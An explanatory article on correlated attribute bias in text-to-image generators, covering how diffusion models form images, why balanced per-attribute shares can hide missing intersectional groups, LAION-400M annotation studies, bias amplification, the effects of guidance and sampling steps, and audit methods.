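# Correlated attribute bias in text-to-image generators and whether editing can remove it

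## Image generators and the joint distribution of attributes

A text-to-image generator, or image generator, is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Qwen-Image. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, many of them from the web, in which gender, occupation, ethnicity and cultural setting occur together in skewed patterns. The models reproduce these patterns in their output. For example, the prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, but every doctor in the resulting pictures has some apparent gender, age and skin colour. Over a few hundred pictures, some kinds of doctor are common and others hardly appear.

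Correlated attribute bias concerns combinations of attributes. A generator may produce plenty of women and plenty of darker-skinned people but almost no darker-skinned women. Counting each group separately will not reveal this bias. Removing it is also a different task from raising the number of women, as a small table of counts shows.

### From prompt to picture

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) lists three main parts that current generators share: a text encoder, a large network that builds the image, and an autoencoder that compresses images and restores them.

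The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word or word fragment. Many systems use CLIP for this, a model that learned to match images with captions. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a newer design that encodes the prompt with a full vision-language model, which takes in both text and images.

The network that builds the image is the denoiser. To train it, developers take a real picture, compress it, add random noise of a randomly chosen strength, and have the network predict that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, minimise the average of

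‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the compressed picture with noise at level t, τ(y) the encoded prompt, and ε_θ the network's prediction. Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws an array of pure random noise, with no picture underneath it. The network predicts the noise, the sampler takes some of it away, and the cycle repeats. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 such steps. After the last step a decoder expands the compressed result into pixels.

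Many recent models use a variant, flow matching, which *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) summarizes. Each training example lies on a straight line between noise ε and a picture x, x_t = (1 − t)ε + tx, with t running from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean picture), and the network learns to predict the velocity x − ε along that line. To generate a picture, the sampler draws noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1. Smith and colleagues consider the sources of bias structurally identical in the two designs, so the discussion below applies to both.

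In Rombach and colleagues' design, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers in the denoiser. Each region of the half-finished image yields a query vector, each word of the prompt yields a key and a value, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the region. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image models, describes the result as a soft alignment between text and picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps the weights for the words "bear" and "bird" in one generated scene, showing which part of the picture each word affects. Qwen-Image-2.0 has no separate cross-attention layers and instead processes text and image together in one shared network.

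Samplers usually add guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction at every step. The guidance scale sets the strength of this effect. Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better, but *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) cites earlier findings that it also narrows the range of outputs and that a higher scale amplifies imbalances between groups.

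### Why an open prompt has many answers

An open prompt leaves the attribute of interest unstated. "A photo of a female doctor" specifies gender but leaves age open. Every prompt is open for some attribute. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, observe that a description of any reasonable length omits much of what a picture has to show. Their example of a woman eating breakfast beside her pet doesn't specify the food or the animal, both of which vary by culture. They warn that a generator that fills in such details risks perpetuating stereotypes.

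The starting noise and the patterns in the trained weights together determine the details that the prompt leaves unspecified. Rombach and colleagues describe the model as learning a conditional distribution, p(z|y), in which some compressed images z are likely and others unlikely given the prompt y. Each draw of noise leads to one sample. The same prompt and noise produce the same doctor again if the sampler adds no further randomness. New noise produces a different doctor, perhaps of a different gender. One picture is therefore very weak evidence about a generator, and a hundred pictures from one prompt only begin to show the shape of the distribution.

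Within a single run the picture takes shape gradually. At high noise many finished pictures are compatible with what the network receives, and its best prediction is roughly their average, which is a blur. As the noise falls, the possibilities narrow. D'Audiffret and colleagues place the coarse content, gender included, in the first phase of this process. Yamamoto and colleagues tested the timing of many kinds of detail. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the denoiser's internal activations at steps 6, 13 and 21, including questions about things absent from the prompt, such as the colour of the letter in a picture of "capital letter a". Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6, which suggests that these settle early. Answers about clothing, hair, colour and texture improved a lot. (A wrong answer at step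 6 does not prove that the hair was still undecided, since the language model may have failed to read it.)

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers where a generator sets attributes that the prompt leaves open. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled each image with a classifier, and checked which layers' activations best predicted the label. The self-attention layers, in which regions of the image exchange information, predicted it better than the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This is consistent with the setup, since a prompt that doesn't specify gender gives the cross-attention layers little to contribute. Shifting the activations in a few of the self-attention layers also changed the attributes of the people in the pictures, which showed that these layers affect the outcome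 as well as predict it.

All of this bears on combinations. Gender, skin colour, hair and clothing emerge in the same run from the same noise, and every step builds on a partly formed image. If that image is on its way to being a woman, the later predictions reflect the women in the training data, with whatever skin colours, ages and clothes went with them. In symbols:

p(gender, skin colour | prompt) = p(gender | prompt) × p(skin colour | gender, prompt)

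The identity holds whichever attribute settles first. If its last factor differs between women and men, the two attributes are correlated.

Some systems add missing details to the prompt before the denoiser starts. Qwen-Image-2.0 includes a prompt enhancer, a language model that expands short requests with details such as lighting, materials and layout. If such a model rewrote "a doctor" as "a middle-aged man in a white coat", it would set the gender before the sampler drew any noise, and the image would reflect the tendencies of both models.

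### One hundred doctors

An attribute is a property of a depicted person or scene that can take several values, such as gender, age, occupation or cultural setting. A generated person has no actual identity, so researchers can only record perceived attributes, which are the values that a viewer or classifier assigns from appearance. In *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of three generators, annotators agreed most about gender and least about skin colour, partly because skin colour is continuous and partly because lighting interfered. Dividing skin colour into lighter and darker, or gender into two categories, is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic manageable.

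Suppose that a generator produces these 100 images for the prompt "a doctor". The numbers are invented.

| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Women | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The four inner cells show the joint distribution, the share of images with each combination of values. The totals at the edge show the marginal shares, each of which covers one attribute regardless of the other: 80% men and 20% women, 60% lighter-skinned and 40% darker-skinned.

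A conditional share is a share within a subgroup. Among the women, 2 of 20 are darker-skinned, or 10%. Among the men, 38 of 80 are, or 47.5%. Reversing the attributes gives a different share, since 2 of the 40 darker-skinned doctors are women, or 5%. *RespoDiff* (2025), a paper on a debiasing method, mentions that 96% of the images for the prompt "a Native American person" showed men. This is a conditional share because the prompt fixes the ethnicity, so it does not measure how often Native American people appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

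Two attributes are independent when the share of one is the same for every value of the other. The share of each combination is then the product of the two separate shares. In the hypothetical generator's images, 20% of people are women and 40% have darker skin, so independence would give 20% × 40% = 8% darker-skinned women, along with 12% lighter-skinned women, 32% darker-skinned men and 48% lighter-skinned men. The generator produces 2% darker-skinned women, a quarter of the share expected under independence.

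The odds ratio summarises this in one number. Among the women, the odds of lighter rather than darker skin are 18 to 2, or 9. Among the men, they are 42 to 38, or about 1.1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1, where 1 would mean independence. Starting from skin colour gives the same ratio, since the odds that a doctor is a woman are 18 to 42 for lighter-skinned doctors and 2 to 38 for darker-skinned doctors. Putting darker skin first gives 1/8.1, or about 0.12, which describes the same association. The smallest cell has only two images, so a single image can change the ratio considerably. If one of the 18 lighter-skinned women had been darker-skinned, the ratio would have been about 5.1.

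### Equal shares do not fix the combinations

Suppose a developer gets both marginal shares to 50/50, so that 100 images of individual people show 50 women and 50 darker-skinned people. Let x be the number of darker-skinned women. Then 50 − x women are lighter-skinned, 50 − x men are darker-skinned, and x men are lighter-skinned. Every value of x from 0 to 50 fits both 50/50 shares. At x = 25 the four groups are equal and the attributes are independent. At x = 0 every woman is lighter-skinned and every man is darker-skinned, and at x = 50 the reverse is true. An audit that measures gender and skin colour separately would give the same perfect score in all three cases.

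If two groups have shares p and q, their overlap can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to the smaller of p and q. In the original table, 20% of the images show women and 40% show darker-skinned people, so darker-skinned women could make up between 0 and 20% of the images.

The more attributes there are, the less their marginal shares determine the joint distribution. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) sorts generated faces into two genders, four racial categories and three age groups, which gives 24 combinations. Six numbers specify all the marginal shares (one for gender, three for race, two for age), while the joint distribution needs 23. The paper tests targets for single attributes and for combinations, and notes that attributes are generally not independent in generated images.

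Checking every pair of attributes is not enough either, because an intersectional group, meaning people who share a combination of attribute values, can be missing even when every pair is independent. Suppose a generator's doctors are always of four kinds, at 25% each: younger lighter-skinned men, older darker-skinned men, older lighter-skinned women and younger darker-skinned women. Gender, skin colour and age are pairwise independent, but no older darker-skinned woman ever appears.

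### Three things called bias

Someone who calls the doctor generator biased may mean that 80% of its doctors are men (a skewed share), that its women are lighter-skinned much more often than its men (a correlation), or that its output departs from a target distribution that somebody has chosen as the right one. Smith and colleagues separate the last sense from the other two by reserving "bias" for measured disparities and "fairness" for a norm. They call a skewed share "representation bias" and use "stereotyping bias" for a correlation in which groups appear with roles, settings or traits that nobody requested.

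A skew and a correlation can each occur without the other. Comparing the original generator with three more invented ones illustrates this. Counts are per 100 images.

| Generator | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 38 | 18 | 2 | 8.1 |
| Skewed shares, no correlation | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
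| Even shares, strong correlation | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Even shares, no correlation | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Whether any of these distributions is biased depends on the target. Only the last one matches an equal split over the four groups. But if the target were a country's medical workforce, and its doctors divided 42, 38, 18 and 2, the original would be exactly right and the last one badly off. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) allows for a uniform target, a real-world one or one that suits a particular population. Which of these is fair is disputed.

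A distance from a target can also leave out important information. *EquiSteer* (2026), another debiasing paper, lists how far the share of women was from one half before any correction. For "doctor" the distance was 0.447 in Stable Diffusion XL and 0.493 in a second generator, SANA-1.5, so one gender filled about 95% of the images in the first and 99% in the second. "Nurse" had a distance of 0.488 in Stable Diffusion XL, close to that of "doctor", but the distances are unsigned, so they do not show which profession came out mostly male and which mostly female. They also do not show how gender was combined with skin colour or age.

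Many remedies work on one concept or one attribute at a time, such as changing the generator so that "doctor" yields more women. That can repair the 80/20 split, but the effect on the four cells depends on the skin tone of the added women. If they keep the old mix of nine lighter-skinned to one darker-skinned, the odds ratio stays at 8.1. The change may also affect untargeted attributes. Shukla and colleagues corrected eight attributes separately across 26 occupation prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in over 29% of cases the correction made the bias in other attributes worse. Editing a single concept can evidently disturb the joint distribution. Can a set of such edits also produce a chosen joint distribution, or do they correct only the totals for each attribute and leave the combinations uncontrolled?

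## How correlations in training data reach the generated image

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images captioned with their alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. LAION-400M, a smaller collection from the same project, has about 400 million such images. Neither collection includes labels for the gender or ethnicity of the people pictured, so researchers who suspected that bias came from the data usually had to compare a generator's output with a substitute, such as labour statistics. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added these labels to the smaller collection. Researchers can use them to compare how often a word appears with women in the data and in generated images.

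### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes links to images, and some of these links stop working over time, so later copies are incomplete. The copy that Girrbach and colleagues used dates from September 2022 and contains 375.7 million image-text pairs, about nine tenths of the original. An object detector found 277 million people in these images. The team excluded people whose bounding box had a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human labels. That left 199,931,986 people in 107.5 million images.

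Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of 3 million people as female, male, mixed (several people in one box) or unclear. The team picked 100,000 boxes from this sample, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used them to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole collection. The classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes, which were easier than average because the three models had agreed on them. Its accuracy on two outside datasets was 95% and 90%.

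Ethnicity was harder to classify. The team used seven categories (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White), found candidate images through keywords in the captions, and again kept only unanimous labels. The resulting classifier reached 87.4%. Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. Their agreement with the classifier on ethnicity, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.638, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. So the classifier does about as well as a second person would, though two people often disagree about ethnicity. On gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

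Men make up about 42% of the labelled people and women 35%. About 28% are White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier detected no usable sign of ethnicity for more than half of the people. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women, which strongly affects what a generator can learn.

### Who appears with which words

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest", and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole collection. In the matching pictures, the share of men was 57% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about triple. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower. Captions with a negative tone followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were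 not neutral, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for pictures of women, and 40% for pictures of Middle Eastern people.

A word search cannot distinguish a suspect from a victim or a police officer, and the list includes "battery", which can also mean a device. This weakens the result as a description of how the web portrays people. The ambiguity matters less for training, because a generator receives the same ambiguous pairs of words and pictures.

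These counts take gender and ethnicity one at a time. For combinations, the team had a vision-language model write a description of each person and used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's vector into a few recurring features, to match the descriptions to a list of 2,392 topics. They then computed the pointwise mutual information of each group i and topic t:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

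The fraction compares how often group and topic occur together with the product of their separate shares, which is what independence would give. PMI is zero under independence and positive when the two occur together more often. These are some of the topics with the highest values for the 14 groups:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
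| East Asian | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, Chinese culture, school and languages |
| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
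| White | men's health, ice hockey, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Some topics are associated with an ethnicity regardless of gender, such as Islam with Middle Eastern people. Others depend on both ethnicity and gender: firearms rank high for Middle Eastern men but not for Middle Eastern women, and management appears only for White men. The list is less reliable evidence than the crime-word counts because it is based on machine-written descriptions rather than the captions that generators learn from, and because some features are matched to the wrong topics. For example, curling, the ice sport, ranks second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair.

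The attributes of the people are also correlated with each other. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran two face classifiers on 79,902 faces from the larger collection and measured every pair of attributes with Ducher's Z. This statistic, which runs from −1 to 1, is the difference between the observed overlap of two groups and the overlap expected under independence, divided by the largest difference possible in that direction. In the earlier invented example of doctors, darker-skinned women made up 2% of images, independence would give 8%, and the minimum possible was 0%, so Z would be (2 − 8)/(8 − 0) = −0.75.

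In the real data, the most consistent pattern was between gender and age. Women were over-represented among younger people and men among older ones, with a Z of 0.35 for women aged 20 to 29. Middle Eastern women were under-represented (−0.32). Angry faces were disproportionately male (0.42) and happy faces disproportionately female (0.19). The two classifiers gave opposite results for Black women, with one showing under-representation and the other slight over-representation, so a claim about a particular intersectional group can depend on which classifier is used.

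### How a caption ties a word to a gender

The denoiser learns to predict noise from captioned pictures, but nothing marks which part of a picture a word refers to. If a web page shows a woman in a blue uniform in a corridor, captioned "Nurse wins regional award", the word "nurse" is paired with the uniform, the corridor, and the woman's face, age and skin colour. Over many such pictures, features that vary from one nurse to the next average out, and those that recur become useful for predicting the noise when "nurse" is in the caption. If most of the nurses are women, features that look female reduce the prediction error just as uniforms do.

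Images showing both men and women could in principle weaken the link between words and gender, since the same caption would accompany both, but they are a small minority. Girrbach and colleagues point out that because of this, and because captions describe the whole image, models have ample opportunity to learn correlations between words and gender. The same reasoning applies to age, clothing or setting. A generator that learns "nurse" from pictures of young women in hospital corridors learns these attributes together, and the joint distribution of attributes in its output will reflect that combination unless something else in the prompt counteracts it.

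The text encoder is a second route. CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion's early versions, also learned from captioned images and can pick up the same associations before the denoiser sees a single picture. (Where in the finished network an association sits is a matter for the editing methods, which try to change it there.)

### A test with 742,000 images

To test whether co-occurrence in the data predicts the output, Girrbach and colleagues took 3,710 words for kinds of people from two published lists, including occupations, roles such as "client" or "homeowner", and adjectives. For each word, they found the LAION-400M captions containing it, kept the pictures showing only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences. They then used the prompt "A picture of a …" to generate 100 images per word with each of Stable Diffusion 1.1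 and 1.4, or 742,000 images in total. They kept those with exactly one person of recognisable gender, generated replacements where needed, and again calculated the share of women.

For the larger of the two word lists, the shares in the data and the output had a correlation of 0.80. A linear fit between them gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself, bias was measured by how close a word lies to pictures of women or men, and R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the pictures used.

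R² is the fraction of the variance between words that the line accounts for. With an R² of 0.64, how often "plumber" or "dancer" appears with women in the captions is a good guide to which word will produce more women in the images. The errors are still sizeable, because the remaining 36% of the variance leaves a typical error of √0.36 = 0.6 times the original spread. If the share of women varied between words with a standard deviation of 30 points, the line's predictions would typically be off by about 18 points.

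The paper summarizes its results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is R², the share of the variation in bias between words that the fit accounts for, and it does not depend on the slope of the line. It therefore does not mean that 60–70% of the surplus of men among generated doctors comes from the data and the rest from the model. A generator that produced exactly half the data's share of women for every word would have an R² of 1 and would still under-represent women badly.

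Part of the unexplained variance comes from the shape of the relationship, which Girrbach and colleagues suspect is an S-curve, with the generator pushing moderate imbalances toward the extremes. But fitting curves raised R² by only one to three points, and many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly images of men. The researchers expect indirect links to explain more of the variance. A word may rarely appear in captions of people but often appear next to another word that often does, and their count of direct co-occurrence misses this link.

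The test is also observational, since nobody changed the data and retrained the generator. The labels cover LAION-400M, while the generators were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the team expects to have similar content. Some of the correlation may come from the text encoder, which was trained on other web data. The generators date from 2022, and the method can't be applied to more recent ones whose developers keep the training data private.

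The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words co-occurred often enough with people who are not White. Suppose 200 usable pictures match a word and Southeast Asian people make up 2% of those shown, which is four pictures. One picture more or fewer would change the estimated share by a quarter, and dividing the four by gender would leave about two in each group. The classifier's uncertainty about ethnicity adds noise. Girrbach and colleagues suggest controlled experiments on rebalanced data. Until someone runs them, the evidence that co-occurrence in the data predicts a generator's output is limited to gender, and there is no comparable result for gender and ethnicity combined.

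### Copying or amplifying

Many papers report that generators amplify bias, but they measure amplification against different baselines. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures and finds that the models under-represent women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Women hold 48% of scientist jobs in those figures but make up only 1–18% of the generated scientists. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) also finds that men's share of the people generated for stereotypically male professions is about 12 percentage points higher than their share in labour data.

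The gap between the workforce and the generated images has two parts: the difference between the workforce and the training data, and the difference between the training data and the output. If pictures of scientists on the web show mostly men, a generator could match their gender ratio exactly and still be far from that of the workforce. Knowing which difference is larger helps in choosing a remedy, since changing the sampler will not correct skewed training data.

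Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the second part for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They generated 500 images for each occupation from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison they sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions contain the occupation's name. With G as the percentage of women in the generated images and T as the percentage in the training images, they defined amplification as

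A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For "engineer", 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones showed women. The generated images were therefore 40 points from an even split and the training images 25, a difference of 15 points. For version 1.4, the difference averaged 12.57 points across prompts and occupations, excluding occupations that lean toward women in one set and men in the other. This seems puzzling because models are trained to match their data.

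Seshadri and colleagues propose that the training images and generated images differ because the training captions and test prompts specify different things. The.captions state the person's gender 59.5% of the time, while the prompts never do. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women indicated gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

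In a hypothetical set of 100 training pictures of mechanics, 20 show women. At the real rates, about 14 of the women's captions and 24 of the men's would mention gender. That leaves about 62 captions that do not, of which 6, or 10%, belong to pictures of women. A model that learned this perfectly would produce 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic", and would seem to have halved the share of women in the training data. The real data for engineers show the same pattern. Women made up 40% of engineers where the caption indicated gender and 10% where it did not, and the generated share was 10%.

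Other mismatches add to the gap. The captions with the word "president" include heads of companies and local associations, while the short prompt produces what look like heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the comparison step by step:

| Training captions compared with | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts: all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
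| Short prompts: captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts: captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Short prompts: similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The same captions, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last row overstates how faithful the model is. Most of those captions specify gender, and the model followed the specified gender 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. For captions that don't specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate under matched conditions but still small.

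The argument convincingly explains much of the original gap, but not all of it. With the strictest matching, 1.1 points of amplification remained for the prompt about a face and 8.7 for the prompt beginning "A portrait photo of". Wording alone also reversed the gender skew for one occupation: attorneys were mostly male in portraits and mostly female "at work". The finding also doesn't make the output more balanced, because people write short prompts, and someone who asks for a mechanic gets the 10% whether the cause is amplification or the habits of caption writers.

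Seshadri and colleagues studied only binary gender. The mechanism could affect combinations of attributes more strongly if captions are especially likely to mention the attributes of someone unusual in two respects, such as an older woman who is a mechanic. A short prompt would then draw on captions that omit these attributes, and most such people would be missing from the images with those captions. Neither their paper nor the LAION-400M test measures this.

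### Guidance

Some of the remaining gap may come from guidance, the step that exaggerates the prompt's effect during sampling. The denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + w × [ε(y) − ε(∅)]

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler overshoots that prediction. Some papers define the scale so that 0 means no guidance, which makes their values lower by one.

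Under idealised assumptions, guided sampling draws pictures x from a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^w, where p(x) is the distribution for the empty prompt and p(y|x) measures how well a picture fits the prompt y. Raising p(y|x) to the power w favours the pictures that fit best. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), this concentrates samples on the dominant kinds of picture and suppresses the rare ones.

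For the joint distribution this has a striking implication, which the 100 invented doctors illustrate. Assume that the empty prompt yields the four groups equally often and that all pictures within a group fit the prompt equally well. Each group's share is then proportional to its unguided share raised to the power w. At w = 2 the shares are squared and rescaled to 100%:

| Guidance scale | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women | Odds ratio |
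|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 2% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 66 |

The total share of darker-skinned doctors hardly changes, from 40% to 41%, but darker-skinned women almost disappear. Squaring the shares also squares the odds ratio. An audit of skin colour alone would find no effect of guidance here. Real generators do not follow the ideal formula this closely. At the common guidance setting of 7.5, the formula would leave only about one woman in a thousand images, but actual shifts are much smaller.

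Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured the effect of guidance where the bias in the data is known. Their datasets included Biased MNIST, which has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and a usual colour for each digit, and BFFHQ, which has faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. (The paper gives the proportion as 95% in its description and 99.5% beside some of the results.) They trained small diffusion models on these sets and counted how often a generated image followed the majority pattern. With the same trained model, the share rose with the guidance scale, from below the level in the data at low scales with few sampling steps to above it at high scales.

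Guidance also affects bias in newer text-to-image models. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) split a generator's distance from a target into model bias, which is the distance at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias, which is the change in distance from that scale to the one in use. They generated faces for 33 occupations at five scales. On FLUX.2, a model from 2025, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the scales averaged 15.9 percentage points.

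Guidance increased the share of an occupation's real-world majority gender more often when that majority was male. Kim and colleagues tested this on 25 occupations with workforce data, each in four wordings. On FLUX.2, the majority gender's share rose in 96.2% of the cases where men are the majority and 39.6% of those where women are. On Stable Diffusion 3 the difference was much smaller, 75.0% against 70.8%.

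The formula suggests why. Guidance pushes the picture away from what the empty prompt would produce. If the empty prompt yields more women than men, a prompt that would otherwise give an even mix ends up with more men. Consistent with this account, guidance made no difference when the share of women was 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. Kim and colleagues then tested the account by shifting the vector for the empty prompt toward "male". That share moved to 52% and 50%, and the asymmetry shrank. A result from the coloured digits also fits. In the ten-digit version, whose average colour is grey, strong guidance removed the grey backgrounds that should have gone with the digit 9.

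Guidance does not set the direction of every skew. Rahman and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 portrayed lawyers as masculine and librarians as feminine across the range of guidance scales, and scientists as close to even. The result for scientists contrasts with the 1–18% women reported in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The difference may come partly from Rahman and colleagues' prompt, which specified a lead scientist in a lab coat and goggles, and partly from their measure, an average of classifier scores. Images in which goggles hide the face could score near the middle, which would bring the average close to even without equal numbers of women and men.

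### Steps and added noise

The number of steps a sampler takes from noise to picture also affects who appears, though users rarely expect it to. Roos and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it was. Picture quality stopped improving long before the share of men stopped rising. Nobody knows the share of women among the training images that correspond to this prompt, so the result cannot show whether the model amplifies the gender imbalance in its data, only that the answer would depend on the number of steps.

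On Biased MNIST, changing only the number of steps moved the share of digits with their usual colour from 0.46 to 0.74. In the version where 90% of the training digits had that colour, the generated share was below 90% with few steps and above it with many. Roos and colleagues hypothesise that using few steps causes early numerical errors that divert some images from the common path, and that later steps restore image quality without returning those images to it.

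Some samplers also add fresh noise between steps. On the coloured digits, more noise produced more of the usual colours, although the team had expected it to help rare combinations by letting the process explore. Their explanation is that most paths lead to a typical picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one. The number of steps mattered in these small models only when the sampler added noise, but it affected Stable Diffusion even without added noise.

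The timing of the noise also mattered. On a scale where pure noise is 80 and a finished picture is 0, noise added above 40 or below 5 made almost no difference. By the time the level had fallen to about 15, an observer could already guess the final background colour in many of the images. The sensitive period is therefore between 40 and 5, while an attribute is taking shape. This agrees with the earlier finding that generators fix coarse content such as gender before fine detail, although the digits are far simpler than faces.

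One experiment by Roos and colleagues tested two correlations at once. In Multi-Color MNIST, each digit has a usual colour on the left half of the background and another on the right, and they set the strength of each correlation separately, for example at 90% and 70%. More steps and more noise strengthened both correlations. However, the paper reports each half separately and does not give the share of digits in which both halves, or neither, had the usual colour, so the effect of sampling on the joint distribution is unknown even in this fully controlled setting. The tests on faces have the same gap. Kim and colleagues found that the shares of four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3 varied by 20.2 points across guidance scales, but they measured race separately from gender and left intersectional groups to future work.

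## Measuring bias across demographic groups and their combinations

An auditor of an image generator usually chooses prompts, generates several images for each, labels the perceived attributes of the people in them, and compares each group's share with a target. Choices at every step can change the result. A sample or classifier that is adequate for gender alone may be far too small or inaccurate for combinations of gender, ethnicity and age.

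### The four steps

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, checked seven tools for measuring gender bias against human labels. They wrote 100 prompts about professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". The words "one real" were meant to prevent crowds and stick figures, but small changes in wording can also change who appears. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 54.8% of the faces with a prompt for the face of "a person" and 22.6% with a prompt for the face of "one person". An audit that uses a single wording may therefore reveal little about the generator's output with other wordings.

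The number of images per prompt varies widely. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* uses one image per prompt from each generator, and *FairImagen* (2025) uses 12. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 for each experiment. Some commercial generators refuse certain prompts. In the 13-model comparison, Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2 refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly those about authority figures, so its nearly even result of 48.5% men is an average over the other 66.

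Three kinds of tool do most of the labelling. FairFace is a face classifier trained on a dataset balanced across race, gender and age. CLIP, an image-text model whose text encoder some generators use, can also serve as a classifier. It compares an image with descriptions such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the closer description becomes the label. Vision-language models label an image by answering multiple-choice questions about it.

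Smith and colleagues sort the fairness targets in the literature into three types. Demographic parity means equal shares for all groups. Proportional representation means shares that match outside statistics, such as those for a country's workforce. Performance parity means that the generator depicts every group equally well, whatever the shares. Their survey also separates manual audits, in which researchers count images or interview users, from automated ones. Automated audits usually use demographic parity as the target, and when they examine combinations of attributes, they rarely go beyond gender and race.

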